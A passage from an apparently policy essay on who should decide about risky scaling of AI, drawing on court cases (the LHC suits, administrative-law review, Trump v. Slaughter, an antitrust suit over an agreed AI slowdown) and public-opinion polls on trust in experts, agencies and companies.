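These four cases are famous for reasons that make them misleading. Ann Arbor, Michigan, tried to regulate recombinant DNA before Cambridge did, but people remember Cambridge because it had Harvard, a theatrical mayor and a sensible outcome. Far fewer people would now recommend lay boards as models if several others had dithered or banned something harmless. Quiet successes by experts are probably missing too, because few people write histories of safety committees that did their job without incident.

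If the physicists who made the ignition calculation had been wrong, nobody would have been left to record it. Suppose that scientists on a thousand different planets each took a gamble with a 10% chance of destroying everything. About 900 planets would survive, and historians on each would write that their scientists had been right. A record of surviving such gambles is therefore very weak evidence of good judgment.

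Harms that a decision prevented leave no record. Nobody has traced an outbreak to recombinant DNA work in Cambridge, which had its own ordinance, or in the many American cities where laboratories followed only the NIH guidelines. The ordinance may have been unnecessary, or it may have prevented an accident that nobody will ever know about. The losses caused by caution are nearly as hard to see. David Baltimore knew which experiments he could not do in 1977, but not what he would have found, and no patient can know that a treatment arrived a year late.

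The cases also differ in ways other than who decided, so we can't tell how much that mattered. The physicists had a question with a definite answer, while the AEC had to weigh cheap electricity against the risk of accidents for decades. The Cambridge board could look at a laboratory's plans, and scientists on both sides were willing to argue in front of it. A lay panel reviewing an advanced AI model might have neither advantage, because the company would treat the details as trade secrets and the most alarming test results could be dangerous to publish.

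The ninety or so communities around Boston might provide better evidence than these famous cases. They adopted their rules at different times and with different degrees of public involvement. A researcher could compare how long companies waited for permits, how many accidents they reported and how residents felt about the laboratories. The accident figures could mislead, because the towns with the strictest rules would probably hear about the most accidents.

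## Court cases reviewing expert judgements of extreme risk

Cambridge's residents could question the scientists because their city council had held up the research. People without such a council often have to go to court. Judges regularly hear experts disagree, usually work in public and give written reasons, so they could be a useful check on a body that decides whether an AI model is safe enough. Their usefulness depends on which questions they are willing to examine and who may bring a case.

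### What a reviewing court examines

Most US federal agencies work under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. A judge reviewing an agency's decision under this law mainly asks whether Congress gave the agency the power to make it, whether officials followed the required procedure, and whether they had adequate reasons. The judge does not ask whether the decision was the best one.

Suppose that Congress let a regulator block any AI model that "materially assists" people in making biological weapons, and that the regulator blocked one. (No such law exists.) A court would treat the company's objections differently:

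| Objection | Example | What the judge does |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator lacked the power | "Materially assists" does not cover a model that only saves an expert some time | Decides independently what the law means |
| The regulator skipped a step | It never published the criteria that the law told it to publish | Decides independently whether this happened |
| The evidence was too weak | The tests used volunteers with no laboratory training | Accepts any reasonable finding, even one that the judge would not have made |
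| The reasons were poor | The regulator ignored a test that pointed the other way | Sends the decision back if officials cannot explain it |

The Supreme Court gave the standard account of what counts as adequate reasons for an agency's decision in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). A federal agency had scrapped a rule requiring new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts, because carmakers planned to fit belts that passengers could easily detach. The justices held that the agency should have explained why it did not simply require airbags. It could still have reached the same decision with better reasons.

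Having a court send a decision back to the regulator for a better explanation works well for car safety, but for AI it protects companies much better than the public. A company whose model the regulator wrongly blocked loses some months, but if the regulator wrongly approved the release of a model's weights, a better explanation comes too late to prevent the release.

It is also hard to sue an agency for doing nothing. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners sentenced to death wanted the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of unapproved drugs in executions. The Supreme Court held that judges should normally presume that they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. Under an AI law that lets a regulator block models but does not make companies seek approval, a company could sue over a block, while people who feared the model could rarely sue over the regulator's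 failure to act. If every model needed approval, both sides would have a decision to challenge. This kind of review does not cover company officers at all, because they are not a public body.

### Whether judges should study the science

In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol, and the Ethyl Corporation, which made the lead additive, sued. The law let the agency restrict additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. Nobody could show how much of the lead in a particular child's blood came from cars, because people also absorbed it from food, paint and water. In 1976 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the order by five votes to four. Judge Skelly Wright wrote for the majority that to endanger people is to put them at risk, so the agency did not have to prove harm before acting.

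David Bazelon and Harold Leventhal both voted to uphold the order but disagreed about how judges should handle such cases. Bazelon thought it "dangerously unreliable" for technically illiterate judges to review scientific evidence. He wanted judges to review the agency's procedures instead, for example by requiring it to let opponents question its experts. Other scientists and the public could then find the mistakes that judges would miss.

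Leventhal replied that Congress had told judges to review the substance of agencies' decisions, and that they could not refuse to do so just because the subject was hard. He said they had to learn enough to see whether the agency had reasoned sensibly. He had earlier suggested giving appeal judges scientific aides.

Americans' average blood lead level fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, as drivers used less leaded petrol. This supports the court's decision but does not show which judge's method was better, since both methods led to the same vote.

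Both methods would be harder to apply in an AI case. Bazelon's method depends on outsiders seeing the evidence, but they could not see a full account of how a model helps someone make a weapon. A court could keep some of the benefit by letting security-cleared lawyers and scientists question the evaluators in private. Leventhal's method requires a judge to learn the field, and in AI the tests change from one model to the next. But a judge could ask why the testers stopped after two weeks, or how they counted borderline answers, without understanding machine learning in depth.

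### Deference on facts and independence on law

The Supreme Court soon rejected Bazelon's approach. The Atomic Energy Commission had adopted a rule that set standard figures for the environmental effects of any reactor's fuel and waste. Its evidence on waste came largely from one official's statement of about twenty pages, and opponents could not cross-examine him. Bazelon's appeals panel overturned the rule's section on waste. In *Vermont Yankee v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978), the Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent, holding that judges may not normally add procedures to those Congress has required. It added that Congress had chosen to try nuclear power, and that courts could not reopen that choice while claiming only to review an agency.

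The Supreme Court reviewed the same rule again in *Baltimore Gas and Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now assumed that certain waste, once buried, would release nothing harmful. It admitted this was uncertain but thought cautious figures elsewhere in its calculations compensated for the uncertainty. The Court upheld the rule, again without a dissent, and held that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. The United States still has no permanent repository for high-level waste from commercial reactors, so nobody has been able to test the assumption.

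Judges therefore defer most where the science is least certain, which is also where experts' own values can most affect the answer. Douglas describes scientists deciding which doubtful slides show cancer. Under *Baltimore Gas*, courts should leave that kind of judgement alone. But the commission in that case disclosed its assumption, and an AI regulator that reported only a "pass" would have a weaker claim to the same deference.

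Courts also used to defer to agencies on legal questions. Under the *Chevron* doctrine of 1984, judges accepted any reasonable reading of an ambiguous law by the agency that administered it. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended this. Fishing companies had objected to paying for government observers on their herring boats, and the Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a law means.

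In *Loper Bright*, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Administrative Procedure Act still requires deferential review of agencies' fact-finding and policymaking. The following year, in a case about a railway in Utah, the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies' environmental studies. But deference has limits. In *Ohio v. EPA*, decided the day before *Loper Bright*, five justices suspended an air pollution plan because the agency had probably failed to answer an important objection.

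Legal and factual questions can be hard to separate. Suppose a model raises the share of novices who complete a dangerous procedure from 2% to 4%. Whether this "materially assists" them could be a question about the meaning of the law, which the judge decides, or about the importance of a test result, on which the judge mostly defers to the regulator. Congress can reduce the doubt by setting a numerical threshold itself or by expressly authorizing the regulator to set one. *Loper Bright* allows such delegation, although judges would still check that the regulator stayed within its instructions.

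### The suits to stop the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider is a 27-kilometre ring of magnets under the Swiss-French border, in which physicists collide protons at almost the speed of light. It belongs to CERN, an organisation of European states. Before it started in 2008, a few people feared that it might produce a microscopic black hole that would grow until it swallowed the Earth. The objectors had great difficulty finding a court that would hear them, although according to the legal blog Conflict of Laws, one would expect any court to have the power to prevent the end of the world, since the consequences would reach everywhere.

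Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, sued in Hawaii over the safety of CERN's collider in Europe. No US law governed the collider's safety, so they relied on a law that makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of their own major projects. Even a win would have brought only a study and a delay. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), the US government had paid $531 million, less than a tenth of the construction cost, and could attend meetings of CERN's governing council but not vote. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA save the world?* explains that this role was too small to make the collider a major federal project, so the judge, Helen Gillmor, dismissed the case.

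Gillmor wrote that the debate "is of concern to more than just the physicists" and suggested that the plaintiffs take it to the politicians. This was of little help to them, because American politicians had no vote at CERN either.

Wagner appealed and lost again, for other reasons. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that a plaintiff needs a credible threat of harm and that "speculative fear" is not enough. It added that a ruling for Wagner would have changed nothing, because the US government did not control the collider and nobody had properly served CERN with court papers.

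The physicists started the collider after Gillmor had heard the arguments but before she ruled, and it broke down after nine days. By the time the appeal judges ruled, almost two years later, it was running again, at higher energies than any earlier machine.

*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) reports that two European suits ended even sooner. A Swiss court dismissed one because a treaty makes CERN immune from lawsuits there. The European Court of Human Rights rejected a request for emergency measures in a short e-mail that gave no reasons.

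The German courts came closest to judging the substance of the claim. A German woman living in Zurich wanted her government, as a member of CERN, to press for capping the collider's energy at a level older machines had already used safely. Her request resembled proposals for pacing AI because it would have let research continue without further increases in energy. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court accepted that she could not be expected to wait for a full trial, because the collider would reach the disputed energy first and, if she was right, the harm would be irreversible.

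BVerfG (2010), a ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, holds that the larger the possible harm, the less likely it has to be before the state must act. Current science must "practically exclude" harm on an apocalyptic scale. If scientists are seriously discussing a comprehensible way such harm could happen, the state must take precautions and must not take part in the activity itself. But the ruling also holds that citizens have to live with possibilities that nobody can ever rule out completely.

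The woman lost because her warning fell into that last group. Even the few scientists who shared her worry claimed only that nobody had disproved it, while most specialists thought it had been disproved. *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) quotes the judges' view that she was "unable to give a coherent account" of how the disaster would happen. The judges also held that weighing a scientific dispute was the government's job, and that a court should check only whether officials had considered the available knowledge and assessed the risk responsibly. Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* reports that a court in Münster later accepted CERN's own safety reports of 2003 and 2008 as showing that the machine was not a hazard.

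A plaintiff worried about advanced AI would have a much better case under the German standard. Leading researchers describe in detail how AI might escape control, and some of the people who build it put the chance of catastrophe above ten per cent. It would be difficult to dismiss that risk as too remote for reasonable concern. The judges would probably still leave the choice of precautions to the German government, which has little influence over a company in California. In the United States, the same plaintiff would have to persuade a judge that the fear was more than speculative and identify a law that the company was breaking.

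### Johnson's case for examining the experts

Eric Johnson, a law professor, thinks a judge could decide a case like the one about the collider without settling the physics. He lists artificial intelligence among the dangers that courts might have to consider next.

Johnson accepts that the usual legal tools fail here. Judges often ask whether anyone has tested an expert's theory, but the plaintiffs wanted to prevent the test. Comparing costs and benefits does not help either, because the size of the loss depends on what one counts. Johnson puts it at $30 quadrillion, using $5 million for each person then alive. Including future generations until the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable raises it to about $4 septillion. Under American accident law, which generally awards nothing for death itself, it might be zero. The loss, L, in the earlier formula for deciding whether to wait could therefore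 take almost any value.

Johnson wants judges to examine how the experts reached their conclusion and what might have led them astray. Scientists had changed their safety argument twice in under ten years. In 1999 they thought that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. By 2001 theorists had shown that the new collider might make one if space has extra dimensions. Scientists then argued that any black hole would evaporate at once, but a leading expert on evaporation questioned that theory in 2004. The 2008 argument relied partly on the survival of eight white dwarfs, very dense old stars that dangerous black holes should have destroyed. The physicists cited a single paper for five of the eight.

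Physicists had also made mistakes in assessing an earlier collider at Brookhaven, on Long Island. One team concluded that it could run safely for 500 million years. Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, pointed out that their figures were consistent with a high chance of destroying the Earth over that time. Another team calculated that, on one set of assumptions, the risk was below one in 5,000, and called this "a comfortable margin of error". A risk of one in 5,000 would have meant over a million expected deaths, against about 7,000 for the limit that Compton reportedly set in the 1940s. After Kent's criticism, the team lowered the figure to one in 50,000 and stopped trying to say what risk was acceptable.

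Few of these authors were independent. Three of the four people who wrote the paper with the one-in-5,000 figure were planning experiments at Brookhaven, and everyone who wrote the two main papers on black holes had a connection with CERN. Johnson argues that it would be a scandal if a drug company relied on a safety panel with such ties.

He also uses an argument by the philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. An expert who calculates a tiny risk is really giving the risk on the assumption that the calculation is sound. The full risk is

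P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an expert calculates a risk of one in a billion. There is a one in 10,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and if it is, the chance of disaster is one in 1,000. The total is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the expert's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error. (These numbers are invented. Ord and his colleagues took about six in 100,000, the share of papers in a medical database that journals had retracted, as a low estimate of how often arguments fail.)

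Courts are well placed to find out how likely a flaw is because they can make an organisation hand over its e-mails and its staff testify under oath. This evidence could show whether people kept quiet about their doubts or felt pressure to meet a start date. Judges can also stop dangerous conduct before it causes harm, though they rarely do. In Johnson's main precedent, a 1946 case, a railway sought to stop a Kentucky coal mine from removing the pillars that held up a mountainside above the track. The trial judge thought a fatal landslide too unlikely to justify an order, but the appeal judges reversed that decision because a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

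A weak point of the method is that the judge must estimate the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Something can be safe even if the argument for its safety is wrong, and e-mails about deadlines do not show how often that happens. A judge who set this chance at one in ten would get a risk a hundred times higher than one who set it at one in 1,000. Choosing the number would require the kind of judgement Bazelon feared judges would make, about psychology instead of physics.

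Doubts about human motives also apply to almost any new science, so a determined opponent could raise them against almost any project. If ten courts each had a 10% chance of wrongly stopping a harmless project, the chance that at least one would do so is about 65%, although appeals could correct some mistakes. Johnson acknowledges that frivolous objectors could manipulate the courts. The collider found the Higgs boson, a long-sought particle, in 2012, and a cautious judge might have delayed that discovery by years. Johnson said only that a judge should hear the evidence, not that a court should stop the collider.

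The method suits cases against AI companies better than it suited those against CERN. AI companies have no treaty immunity, and several have offices within reach of US federal courts. They also gain far more from releasing a model than physicists gained from running a collider. Physicists could cite the survival of stars over billions of years as evidence of safety, while no one has comparable evidence for a new kind of AI. However, a judge would need a legal basis for hearing the case, and a warning about future AI might not count as a threatened injury unless it was very specific.

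### Whether Congress can still protect experts from the president

Courts defer to agencies partly because agency staff know more than judges do. That reason is weaker if a president can dismiss the experts for an unwelcome answer. *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court precedent, allowed Congress to protect members of expert commissions from dismissal without good cause. The Court overruled it on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, in which Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, challenged her removal by President Trump (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). The justices held by six votes to three that officials who exercise executive power must be removable at will. Executive power includes issuing rules for private parties, deciding cases against them and suing them.

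The majority presented the president's wider dismissal powers as a matter of democratic accountability. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes Roberts as saying that officials whom the president can remove are "accountable to the President, and the President to the people". The argument follows the chain that Bovens traces from voters to officials. But voters choose a president every four years on hundreds of issues, and would seldom learn why an AI regulator had been dismissed. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed to more than a century of independent agencies and predicted chaos over which officials the ruling covers.

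On the same day, the Court sided with a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes this as a narrow ruling that she had not had a chance to argue her case. The Congressional Research Service adds that the Court upheld the governors' protection from dismissal because of the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition". A new AI regulator would have no such tradition.

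Tucker's advice to give regulators long, secure terms is therefore probably unconstitutional in the United States for any body that can block a model. Congress still has other ways to protect such a body:

- It can require the Senate to approve appointments.
- It can require a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a bare majority, before the body acts. A member from the opposition party could then prevent a purely partisan decision, but the body would be slower and might not be able to act at all.
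- It can set procedures that officials must follow and that courts will enforce.
- It can give the body its own source of money. The Supreme Court upheld the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding from the Federal Reserve in 2024.

Roberts also accepted that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work. An office that tested AI models and reported to Congress could perhaps have protected experts, as long as someone else decided whether to block a model. This would fit Tucker's narrower arrangement, in which experts certify test results and elected politicians decide how much risk to accept.

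Courts still have one partial remedy for political interference. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question from the census because the official reason for it seemed "contrived". Judges could similarly refuse to defer to a safety finding if the record showed that politicians had dictated it, but an official who changes a finding for fear of dismissal may leave no record of why.

### Export controls and the limits of ordinary review

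An agency can avoid most of this scrutiny by acting under a law that exempts it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which governs exports of sensitive goods, software and technology, exempts the Commerce Department's work under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. Officials do not have to invite public comment on a new restriction, and a company generally cannot sue on the ground that their reasons were poor. A company facing a fine still gets a formal hearing.

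Companies can still argue that officials exceeded their legal powers, but the test is severe. In 2020 Commerce restricted exports to Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, over alleged forced labour. The company argued that the law did not allow restrictions for that reason, but in 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the measure. Because export controls are exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act, it was not enough for the company to offer a better reading of the law. It had to show that officials had plainly violated a specific limit on their powers. *Loper Bright* may not help much in such cases, because it interpreted the same Act.

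An AI company could also bring constitutional claims. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farms near a US Navy site in Oregon. The law barred courts from reviewing his decision, but in 2014 the same appeals court held that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it reply. An AI company could make the same argument about a model it had already built. It might also argue that computer code is a form of speech. In 1999 an appeals panel accepted this argument against export licences for encryption software, but the full court withdrew the decision for rehearing, and the government relaxed its rules before the judges ruled again. Nobody knows whether the argument would succeed for model weights.

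Anyone contesting the June 2026 order that made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models would have had to rely on these grounds. The government let the company restore the models on 1 July, less than three weeks after the order. A judge can rule on an emergency request in that time but can rarely finish a case, and once officials lift an order, they can argue that there is nothing left to decide. A company that expects to need the same officials' cooperation on its next model also has a reason not to sue them. Members of the public, whether they wanted the models or feared them, would have had even less chance of getting the government's reasons through a court.

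### The suit over an agreed slowdown

Private companies that slow AI development together can face antitrust claims. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they hope to represent all US subscribers and allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, making their subscriptions worth less.

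The alleged agreement was made mostly in public. On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and leaders at the other three companies responded favourably the same day. Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" of antitrust law for some safety talks, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies did not need to wait for one. The complaint also cites a July statement, signed by senior staff at several laboratories, which mentioned the "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

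The plaintiffs object that the companies chose to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI could kill everyone if "private self-serving agreements" controlled its safety. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. US law generally protects joint requests to the government, so they give up little by accepting these requests.

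The companies had made no public comment by the day after the filing. Cases like this often take years, and a judge would normally decide first whether the complaint describes an agreement. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), alleging that rivals behaved alike is not enough. Four industry leaders praising the same idea on one day may suggest an agreement, or only that they all thought the idea sensible.

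If AI companies did agree to limit competition, safety might be a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a national engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that clients who chose on price would get dangerous buildings. The justices refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had decided in favour of competition. By the same reasoning, AI companies that think racing is dangerous should ask Congress to change the law. But Congress can take years to act, and the companies would be coordinating mainly because the danger may come sooner than that.

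A judge could decide this case without determining how dangerous AI is. If the plaintiffs won, each company's officers would make their own scaling decisions under pressure from rivals, and would be no more accountable to the public than before. The subscribers may also have an easier time establishing standing than Wagner, because they can point to a monthly bill rather than a possible future catastrophe.

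## Surveys and experiments on whom the public trusts to decide

Most Americans would probably welcome an AI slowdown, as polls have repeatedly found since 2025. Pollsters have had much more trouble finding out whom people would trust to order one.

### Slower, but not stopped

In late September 2026 the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. A quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it too slow.

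Other polls on whether AI is moving too fast give different figures. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports 71% agreement in an Economist/YouGov poll in May, while Fox News found about 60% earlier in the year. In September, half of the voters agreed in a poll described in Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026). Fox News asked registered voters about the use of AI, while AP-NORC asked all adults about its development, so the differences don't mean that opinion swung by twenty points.

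People who want AI to slow down do not necessarily want it to stop, according to the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* But polls have found majority support for a pause. In a Wall Street Journal poll reported in October 2026, 57% supported immediate federal regulation and 63% supported a pause. An older survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities found 51% support for a pause on AI research, when YouGov was finding 58% to 61%. Rethink Priorities thinks its more neutral wording may explain the gap.

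The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against unsafe AI development, commissioned one of the few surveys about much more capable systems. The polling firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", meaning systems that significantly outperform the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% wanted superhuman AI either never developed (30% of the sample) or not developed until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted it developed as quickly as possible.

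The description was fairly balanced. It mentioned both enormous benefits and extreme risks, although it also stated that many researchers expect a rapid jump to superhuman AI. Many respondents had probably never thought about the subject, so the survey measures their reactions to a short briefing more than their existing beliefs.

The answer "until proven safe" also doesn't specify who would judge the proof. Two people could both choose it, one trusting a company's safety team and the other trusting only an international panel, and then disagree about whether a particular system should be released.

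### How much the wording matters

Fathom, an organisation that wants outside experts to have a bigger role in AI oversight, tested how support for slowing AI changes when a question mentions a tradeoff. In Fathom's *AI Governance*, 83% of Americans supported slowing AGI development (AI that roughly matches humans across most tasks) until people understand the risks better. When the question added that countries would coordinate the slowdown, respondents split almost evenly. Support fell further when the question mentioned that the United States would give up some control over its own AI decisions. Asked to choose directly, 49% preferred international coordination and 41% full American control.

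The version that mentions the cost is closer to the choice a government would face, since a slowdown in one country might achieve little if its rivals carried on. In terms of the earlier formula, the 83% had heard about the possible loss, L, but almost nothing about the cost of waiting, C.

Support for AI safety measures stays high, though, when questions mention slower innovation. Fathom found 86% support for trust and verification even with that trade-off stated. In a 2025 Gallup poll, about 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred speed. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77% wanted companies to build AI slowly and get it right, while 23% wanted them to build it quickly and make mistakes along the way. The University of Maryland (2025) found people receptive to the argument that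 regulation harms innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured five regulations that Congress was considering. So Americans seem quite willing to give up some speed for safety and much less willing to give up national control.

Respondents also tend to agree with the statements pollsters show them. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 52% of people who worked in AI supported unrestricted development. An even larger share supported slow, heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both.

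Poll results also depend on the list of possible answers. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group opposing plans in Congress to override state AI laws, said in an April 2026 memo that voters trust the states over the federal government to regulate AI by more than three to one. But in a December 2025 Fox News poll on who should oversee AI, 26% chose state governments and a combined 35% chose Congress or the president, so supporters of those plans could cite a poll too.

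Gold's poll has a similar weakness. Democratic and Republican voters agreed that the American public should decide the future of AI, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, but few people would choose the billionaires. The poll was for a new group started by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had campaigned against. Its finding does not help to choose between Congress, an agency and a citizens' assembly, since supporters of each would say their choice represents the public.

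### Wanting regulation and choosing a decider

In October 2026, Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less. Majorities of both parties, frequent users and people who love the technology wanted more (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In the spring, 65% of the 1,330 citizens surveyed by the Annenberg Public Policy Center said the government had done too little.

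"Regulation" could mean labels on fake videos, limits on chatbots for children, or a licence for every new model. Someone who wants all of these may still not want a federal official to decide whether a company can release its next system. A law that only required companies to publish their test results would also be regulation, but it would leave the scaling decision with them.

Pollsters who ask about particular bodies get very different results:

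| Pollster | Question, in short | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Which three do you most trust to regulate AI? | Independent experts 48%, a new federal agency 33%, AI companies 21%, an international organisation 21%, none of them 17% |
| Fathom | Whom do you trust to govern AI? | Independent experts 71%, tech companies 61%, federal agencies 51%, elected officials 37% |
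| Fox News, December 2025 | Who should oversee AI? | Tech industry 28%, state governments 26%, Congress 24%, the president 11%, nobody about 10% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Do you trust AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used? | Yes 15% |

Trust in companies therefore ranges from 15% to 61%. Fathom's percentages add up to 220, so respondents could evidently trust several bodies at once, and somewhat trusting a company didn't require them to trust any other body less. Anthropic asked nearly 52,000 Americans about trust to make decisions, which is a stronger form of trust. The result is also awkward for Anthropic, which is a reason to take it seriously.

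The Fox News poll did not offer experts or a specialist agency as options, so some of the 28% who picked the industry may have wanted somebody who understood the technology. The four-point gap between the industry and Congress was also within the margin of error, which is about 4.5 points for a difference between two such answers in the poll's sample of 1,001 voters (Balara, 2025, *Fox News Poll*).

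Independent experts rank first whenever surveys offer them as an option, partly because respondents can imagine the experts they like best, while they know Congress and its failures from the news. If a pollster named an actual panel and said who paid its members and how they had last voted, the panel's lead would probably shrink. Naming a panel would also bring back Viehoff's problem, since people who agree that experts should judge AI may disagree about which researchers are the experts.

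The survey question closest to the scaling decision is in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which asked who should determine "whether and how to develop" advanced AI. International scientific organisations came first, national regulatory agencies second, independent scientific organisations third and the companies fourth. About half of adults favoured one of the two kinds of scientific organisation.

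The survey also tested how well people knew what current AI could do. Low scorers ranked the companies first, while high scorers ranked them behind both kinds of scientific organisation. But people who called themselves experts, used AI a lot or worked in technology were more open to company involvement, much like the low scorers, so the survey doesn't clearly show that understanding AI makes people trust its makers less. These groups may know more than the quiz could measure, or their jobs may affect their opinions.

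*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a RAND Corporation survey of 2,000 adults, conducted in March and April 2025. Nearly 80% rated the importance of overseeing the most capable AI systems at six or more out of ten, and 48% rated it ten. But when asked whom they would trust most "to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI, respondents most often answered "none of the above". Among those who did choose, more than half picked a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and companies.

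Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion, but it could equally mean distrust of everyone listed. The two would call for different remedies, because people with no opinion might accept any competent body once it existed, while people who distrust every institution might reject even a competent one.

Each extra point respondents gave the importance of oversight, on a ten-point scale, raised their estimated odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" by about 23%. It also raised the odds of choosing the US government by 12% and lowered the odds of choosing private firms by about 9%. Respondents who worried about Chinese leadership in AI were more likely to choose the US government or private firms. This fits Fathom's finding that support for international coordination weakens when people think about national control.

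### Distrust of elected politicians

Even if people want political control of AI, they don't seem to want current politicians to exercise it. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% said neither party could do a good job on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% trusted the Republicans more. Fox News found that 63% had no faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, a figure that has barely changed since 2023. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters thought neither the administration nor Congress took AI's risks seriously enough.

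GovAI (2019) reported that Americans placed the most trust in universities and the military to build AI. Trust in every group was low in 2022, according to figures published by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025). Only 8.5% of respondents mostly or strongly trusted Congress to keep society's best interests in mind as AI developed. University scientists were the most trusted, at 23.2%, ahead of industry scientists at 17.8% and the courts at 17.6%.

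The public seems to want a government body free of politics to regulate AI. According to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), 74% of voters in a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll wanted a bipartisan government agency to do so. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress probably can't create quite the agency they have in mind, because the president could dismiss members of any commission with the power to block a model. Voters might feel differently about an agency on those terms, and a pollster could easily ask them.

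Most voters say they distrust politicians, which is in some tension with the view that accountability must run through elected representatives, as it does in Bovens's chain from voters to officials. But voters can distrust Congress and still want the power to replace it. A voter who prefers experts to politicians on AI may still expect politicians to sack experts who do badly, and might be alarmed to learn that nobody could.

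### Procedure and outcome

Polls ask people whom they trust before a decision is made, but legitimacy in the survey researchers' sense matters most afterwards, when people have to live with a decision they dislike. Researchers have to separate the effect of the procedure from the effect of "outcome favourability", meaning whether someone got the result they wanted. This is difficult with real decisions, because people who like a result tend to call the process fair.

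An experiment can separate the two if chance determines both who decides and what they decide. Suppose that researchers ask people whether they want a new AI model released. They then tell each person, at random, that either company officers or a panel answering to Congress made the decision, and that the model was either released or held back. People rate how willing they are to accept the decision, from 0 to 10. The averages might look like this (the numbers are invented):

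| Who decided | People who got the result they wanted | People who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Company officers | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Panel answering to Congress | 8.0 | 4.5 |

The panel raises acceptance by 1.0 among winners and 1.5 among losers, an average of 1.25. Getting the wanted result raises it by 4.0 under the officers and 3.5 under the panel, an average of 3.75, which is three times the panel's effect. Losers under the panel are still much less accepting than winners under the officers. But the panel raises acceptance most among losers, who are the people a government needs to persuade.

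Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), based on interviews in Chicago, argued that people who thought the police and courts had treated them fairly were more likely to see those institutions as legitimate, even when they did not get the outcome they wanted.

In *Which Decision-Making Arrangements Generate the Strongest Legitimacy Beliefs?* (2012), Peter Esaiasson, Mikael Gilljam and Mikael Persson ran a randomised field experiment in which some people took part directly in a collective decision and others had it made for them. Taking part personally did most to make people regard the decision as legitimate.

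This would be hard to reproduce for a scaling decision. In a small group, each member can see that their vote matters, but a national referendum on an AI model would give each voter almost no influence, and every model would need its own referendum. Direct voting is also the slowest of the available arrangements.

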